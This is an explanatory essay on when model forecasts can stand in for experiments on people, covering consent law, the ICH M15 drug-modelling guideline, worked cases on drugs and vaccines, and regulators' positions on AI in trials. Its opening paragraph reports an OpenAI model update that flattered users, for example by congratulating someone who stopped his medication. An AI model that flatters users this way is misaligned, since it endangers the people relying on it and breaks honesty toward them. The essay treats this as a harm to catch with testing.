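Offline tests could have prevented much of this exposure. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while but had no test for it in its release process. A tester can pose as a man who wants to stop taking his medication and see whether the model congratulates him, without putting any patient at risk. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and block releases over problems of this kind even when A/B tests look good. For some updates, it also plans an early phase in which users can choose to try the new version and give feedback, so the people exposed at that stage would have agreed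 to it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

US rules on human research do not cover most tests that companies run on their users. A drug company has to get consent for its trials because the FDA regulates them, but a social network that pays for its own experiment usually does not have to. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, written for the journal that had published the Facebook study, Verma (2014) said that the company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Two of the paper's three authors had been at Cornell University, but its ethics board had decided that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal normally requires authors to follow the Common Rule, and Verma expressed concern that users had not given consent and had no way to opt out.

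Minnesota law requires social media platforms to publish a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, along with certain results, such as how the experiment affected users' viewing of content they consider low quality (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025). It applies to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325M.32 Scope; Exclusions*). The law would have required Facebook to describe its experiment, but not to report the effect on users' moods. It doesn't give users a right to refuse, and it doesn't cover an online shop's tests.

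The European Union's AI Act does require consent, but only for a narrow class of tests. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text after the changes that took effect in July 2026. The Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a product's release, but this exemption leaves out testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to test a high-risk system this way before release, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet several conditions:

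- It has to submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law says otherwise.
- The people in the test must give informed consent beforehand, though there is an exception for law enforcement.
- They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
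- The test can last six months, and the company can extend it once by another six.

These rules don't cover most A/B tests, because recommending a film or changing a banner is not normally high-risk. They probably would not have covered the GPT-4o update either, since a general chatbot isn't high-risk by default. The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The Zurich researchers used existing models, so it is unclear whether they could have relied on this exemption.

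The Act separately bans companies from using any AI system, high-risk or not, with purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Using a simulator to find the message most likely to sell a pair of shoes would rarely meet that test, even if the message includes a false deadline, although consumer law may forbid that.

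The Act's other requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They include checks before a system's release, but no general duty to get consent from the people it will be used on. A company could therefore ask 500 job applicants for permission to test its ranking software on them, then sell it to employers who use it on 500,000 others without asking them.

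## How sure a model must be before a decision rests on it

If a model picks the better of two options nine times out of ten, a newspaper could use it to choose headlines, but a hospital should not use it to choose between two heart drugs that nobody has compared in patients. Evidence is sufficient when collecting more would do more harm than the mistakes it would prevent. Collecting more costs money, exposes participants to risk, and makes everyone else wait for a treatment that may be good. The harm from a mistake depends on how badly it hurts each person, how many people it reaches, and how long it goes unnoticed.

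Drug regulators now share a procedure for part of this judgement. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules, adopted the M15 guideline in January 2026. It took effect in the European Union on 23 July, according to EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). The American version, FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), came out in June and is not binding on companies or the agency. The guideline covers computer models whose results a company uses as evidence about a drug, from equations for how fast the body clears it to machine learning. Before M15, companies could not be sure that regulators in different countries would accept such evidence, and the quality of their applications varied, according to Eglovitch's *ICH adopts M15 guideline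 on model-informed drug development* (2026).

### The steps of M15

Suppose a company sells a weekly injection for psoriasis, a skin disease, and wants to offer a larger monthly dose. It has a model of drug levels in the blood. Under M15 it would work through these steps:

1. Question of interest. The company states what it wants to know, here whether the monthly injection controls the disease as well as the weekly one. The question can be broader than anything the model computes.
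2. Context of use. It describes the model, the data behind it and its role in the answer. It also lists the other evidence, such as trials in which patients did about equally well on a wide range of doses.
3. Model influence. It rates how much weight the decision puts on the model compared with the other evidence. If the model is the only evidence, the rating should generally be high. Here the old trials help, so it might be medium.
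4. Consequence of a wrong decision. It rates how severe the harm could be and how likely a wrong decision is to cause it. If the monthly dose is too weak, rashes come back and patients return to the weekly injection, so the rating might be low.
5. Model risk. It combines the ratings for influence and consequence. Two low ratings give a low risk, and two high ratings give a high one. If they differ, whichever matters more in that case may decide, and the company has to justify its choice.
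6. Model evaluation. It checks the code and equations for errors, compares the predictions with data, and shows that the model suits this particular question. The higher the risk, the stricter the tests. M15 encourages companies to test the model on independent data, which can be essential for some uses.

Model risk therefore depends on how a company uses a model, not on how good the model is. A rough forecast of how many patients will drop out of a trial is low-risk because the trial goes ahead anyway, but even a very good forecast is high-risk if it replaces the trial.

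M15 doesn't turn these ratings into a required accuracy. The company proposes criteria for each case and tries to agree on them with the regulator beforehand. The rating of consequences reflects how severe and likely the harm is, but M15 does not mention how many people a mistake would affect. It also has no rating for the cost of running a trial instead.

### Five decisions

M15 applies only to drugs, but its questions can also be asked about a headline or a price. The ratings below are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

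| Decision | Evidence besides the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a headline for an article | None | High | Low | Low |
| Raise the price of insulin by 30 percent | Sales after smaller price rises | High | High | High |
| Give a cancer drug every six weeks instead of every three | Trials of the drug at several doses | Medium | High | Medium |
| Approve a gene therapy for a fatal childhood disease, tested without a control arm | Outcomes of the treated children | Medium | High | Medium to high |
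| Approve a preventive drug for millions of healthy people | Small safety trials | High | High | High |

The headline is the easy case because a bad one loses some clicks and an editor can replace it within the hour. The low consequence therefore matters more than the model's high influence. That changes if the headline could mislead people about something important, such as whether a cancer treatment works.

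The first problem with modeling the price rise is that the seller and people with diabetes have different questions of interest. The seller probably wants to know whether revenue will rise, which a model built on past sales may predict well. People with diabetes want to know whether anybody will go without insulin. In 2019 Darby Herkert and colleagues at Yale reported that a quarter of the patients they surveyed at one diabetes clinic had used less insulin than prescribed because of the cost. Sales records may show that people bought less insulin, but not who became ill.

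An ordinary A/B test would be no less harmful, because it would charge some patients more for a medicine they need. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, tested prices in a better way. Researchers randomly assigned families to insurance plans that required them to pay different shares of their medical bills, and compensated them so that nobody would lose money by taking part. People who had to pay a share cut back on effective care about as much as on ineffective care. A seller could run a similar experiment with volunteers. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle how many people it is acceptable to leave without insulin to raise revenue.

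M15 fits the new dosing schedule best, because earlier trials supply much of the evidence and researchers can check the model against blood samples. Regulators can still disagree, as the European Commission and the FDA at first did over pembrolizumab's six-week schedule. Written ratings would at least show whether they disagreed about the model or about how much a small loss of survival matters.

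How sure a model must be before it can support a decision about a gene therapy depends heavily on the disease. Babies with the most common severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, usually die or need permanent ventilation before the age of two. In a US trial of the gene therapy Zolgensma, 20 of 22 babies were alive without permanent ventilation at 14 months, compared with 6 of 23 untreated babies in earlier records. Even if untreated babies today were twice as likely to reach that point as those in the records, a useless therapy would produce a result this good in only about one in 8,000 trials. The forecast of how the babies would have fared untreated could therefore be quite poor and still support the right decision.

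Duchenne muscular dystrophy is also fatal, but it progresses over many years and at different speeds in different patients. In 2023 the FDA approved the gene therapy Elevidys for boys aged four and five because, after treatment, their muscles made a shortened form of the protein they lack. Later that year a randomized trial of 125 boys found no statistically significant improvement in movement over a placebo after one year. In 2025 two older boys died of liver failure after the treatment. Parents of a dying child may reasonably accept weaker evidence than a regulator would, but a gene therapy can't be removed from the body, and having one usually prevents a child from getting a better one later.

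A healthy person has little to gain from a preventive drug, so even a rare harm can outweigh the benefit. In 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Within a year doctors had linked it to a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The trials had found five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few to show whether the vaccine had caused them. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial on more than 60,000 infants. A model could have helped choose the dose, but it couldn't have measured a rare harm that doctors barely understood.

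Yet rotavirus was then killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, and RotaShield would probably have saved far more children than it harmed. Given the same evidence, an American regulator could reasonably reject the vaccine and a regulator in a poorer country could reasonably accept it.

### The cost of a trial and the cost of a mistake

Suppose 100,000 people are waiting for a new heart drug, and a model predicts that it will prevent 4 deaths a year per 1,000 people who take it. If the model is wrong, the drug will cause 4 extra deaths a year per 1,000, less than a tenth of the harm that encainide and flecainide did. The company could run a two-year trial with 20,000 of these patients, half of them on a placebo. Assume for simplicity that the trial always gives the right answer.

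If the drug works, running the trial leads to 720 extra deaths, because 90,000 people go without the drug for two years, 10,000 in the placebo arm and 80,000 outside the trial. If the drug is harmful, the trial leads to 80 extra deaths, all in the arm that gets it. Skipping the trial leads to no extra deaths if the drug works, but if the drug is harmful, it leads to 400 a year until somebody notices. The table shows the expected number of deaths.

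| Chance that the model is wrong | Run the trial | Skip it, harm noticed after 1 year | Skip it, harm noticed after 5 years | Skip it, harm noticed after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 656 | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| 30% | 528 | 120 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

If doctors would notice the harm within a year, skipping the trial saves lives as long as the model has less than a 69 percent chance of being wrong. If it takes them 5 years, the limit falls to 27 percent, and if it takes them 20 years, to 8 percent. Whether to rely on the model therefore depends on how quickly doctors would notice harm after approval, as well as on how likely the model is to be wrong.

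Eighty of the deaths are among the trial's own participants whether or not the drug works, in the placebo group if it does and in the drug group if it doesn't. Ethical objections to trials usually concern these people, but in this example, delaying treatment for patients outside the trial does more harm, and so does skipping the trial and failing to notice the drug's harm. A company can sometimes reduce both problems. If its factory can supply only half of the patients in the first year, a lottery for the first doses would work as a trial without delaying treatment any further.

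The example assumes a worse outcome than is typical, because a drug that fails is more often useless than deadly. If a wrong forecast led only to wasted money and mild side effects, a much less reliable model would be acceptable. Some treatments need a more reliable model, because patients who take the new drug give up an older one that works.

The chance that a model is wrong is also hard to know, and it isn't the same as the model's error rate in tests. If only 10 of every 100 candidate drugs work, a model that correctly judges 80 percent of both the drugs that work and those that don't will pass 8 good drugs and 18 bad ones. A simulation can likewise flag more useless messages than useful ones.

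A model's record on real forecasts is better evidence, but it takes a long time to build. If a model correctly predicted 20 trials out of 20, one could be 95 percent confident only that its error rate was below about 14 percent. Showing an error rate below 8 percent with the same confidence would take 36 correct predictions in a row. RCT-DUPLICATE, one of the most careful projects of this kind, made predictions for two unfinished trials.

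### Who has to prove it, and who gains from a mistake

The company that wants to sell a drug usually also owns the model. Under M15, the company's team rates the model's influence and risk and decides whether its results count as evidence, and the regulator then reviews that work.

A company's model can overestimate a drug's benefit even if nobody cheats. Modelers make dozens of defensible choices, such as which past patients to include. If a team builds five equally reasonable versions with independent errors and submits the most favorable one, its estimate will on average be too optimistic by more than one standard error. People also look harder for mistakes in a model that predicts failure.

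M15 gives some protection against this by recommending that companies write down the analysis before they see the data or run the model, justify any changes, and make the data and code available to regulators. But these are recommendations, and a company that builds a model from finished trials has often already seen the results.

Since 1994, modelers in a competition called CASP have predicted protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Many biologists came to trust Google DeepMind's AlphaFold because it did so well in the 2020 round. Regulators could similarly ask companies to submit a model's forecast before each trial's results come out, whether or not the company wants to use the model as evidence. Companies couldn't leave out the failures, and over a few years regulators would learn which kinds of model deserve trust.

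Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a drug works before selling it. Two reasons for this rule apply equally to evidence from models. The company holds the data and gains from a mistake in its favor, while patients suffer the harm. And about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so without good evidence the best guess about a new drug is that it will fail.

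The burden can also harm patients by delaying good drugs or keeping them off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that the loss to patients outweighed the gain, although drug launches also fell in European countries. Regulators may also be too cautious, because a harmful drug causes a scandal while nobody can name the people who died waiting for a good one. In the example above, up to 720 people die waiting. But these delays seem a better argument for faster trials and early access for dying patients than for trusting the seller's estimate of its own model's errors.

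### Decisions that need no proof

Most commercial decisions have no such requirement. A shop can raise the price of baby formula or redesign its website without showing anyone a forecast.

Advertising is a partial exception. Since the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. It decides how much evidence a claim needs by weighing factors that include the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, and the cost of getting the evidence, which M15's ratings leave out. But the requirement applies only to what a company says about its product, so a company that changes the product without advertising the change doesn't have to substantiate anything.

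The best argument for a wider duty is the number of people affected. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users reached far more people in a weekend than most drugs ever do. Users often can't tell whether a change has harmed them, and only the company has the data to find out.

The case against a duty to justify changes is also strong. Most changes are trivial and easy to reverse, and unhappy customers can often go elsewhere. A company that had to justify every change would make fewer improvements. Large companies, which have more data and lawyers, would cope better than small ones. A badly written duty could discourage companies from measuring harm if they had to report only the harms they knew about.

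These objections are convincing for headlines and banners but not for insulin, because people who need it can't stop buying it. A reasonable duty would cover only decisions that could cause severe or hard-to-reverse harm. The company would have to record who might be hurt, what evidence it has and how it will watch for harm after the change. M15's assessment table has only ten rows, so the form need not be a burden. Gathering the evidence would cost more than filling in the form, but a mistake would also be expensive.

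### Where regulators stand

No recent document, including M15, gives companies general permission to replace trials with models. The FDA's Bayesian draft guidance and the European opinion on PROCOVA allow past data or forecasts to support a trial under certain conditions. In January 2026 the FDA and EMA released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. The FDA (2026) described them as a foundation for good practice.

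The FDA wants to try AI in early trials, when a drug company is still looking for a safe dose. Its *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), published in April as a request for comments, lists uses such as recruiting patients, choosing when to raise the dose, monitoring safety and deciding sooner whether to go on to the next phase. It does not propose replacing participants with simulated ones. At about the same time, the agency announced two trial studies with AstraZeneca and Amgen whose results it will receive as they come in, according to Eglovitch's *FDA announces efforts to advance real time clinical trials*.

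The FDA asks how to measure agreement between decisions made with AI and those made the traditional way. Agreement would be a poor test of success, because most drugs that pass early trials fail later, and a model that always agreed with the traditional decisions would repeat their mistakes. The FDA also asks how to measure a fall in late-stage failures, which is a much better test but would take years. By July the pilot was still a proposal, and companies and academics were asking the agency for clearer objectives, specific metrics and a governance structure, as RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reported.

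China has sounded more enthusiastic. In June 2026 its drug regulator, the NMPA, and three other government departments encouraged companies to simulate and improve treatment plans on virtual patients before real trials, according to Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the Key*. The story probably refers to the revised rules for drug trials that the same four bodies issued on June 8. *Navigating the New GCP* (Wang and Gao, 2026) describes those rules, which took effect on September 1, as a realignment of compliance.

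The rules are more cautious than that. Under NMPA's *Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials (Revised 2026)* (2026), new technologies must meet ethical, scientific and legal requirements. In *China bolsters integrity of clinical trials*, Wang (2026) reports that Cui Hao, an official at the regulator's inspection center, said the rules encourage the use of AI but treat the protection of participants and the reliability of data as a "red line".

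Chinese businesses have taken the news as a signal anyway. According to Yicai Global, the founder of a medical modeling company told Health Insight that four groups of clients had asked for virtual patients within a month. A hospital in Shandong has budgeted 2.6 million yuan, about $387,000, for a virtual trial system. The founder, who stands to gain from such sales, called this a shift in regulatory consensus. But he also said there isn't yet enough data to build reliable twins for rare diseases, where demand is strong. Huxiu's *AI医生”卖不出去，“AI患者”却已经被标到了260多万* (2026) cites an industry veteran who says regulators have not made clear what evidence from digital twins may replace, or what standard it must meet. For now, he says, companies can use twins mostly in the earliest research, for example to decide which patients to enroll.
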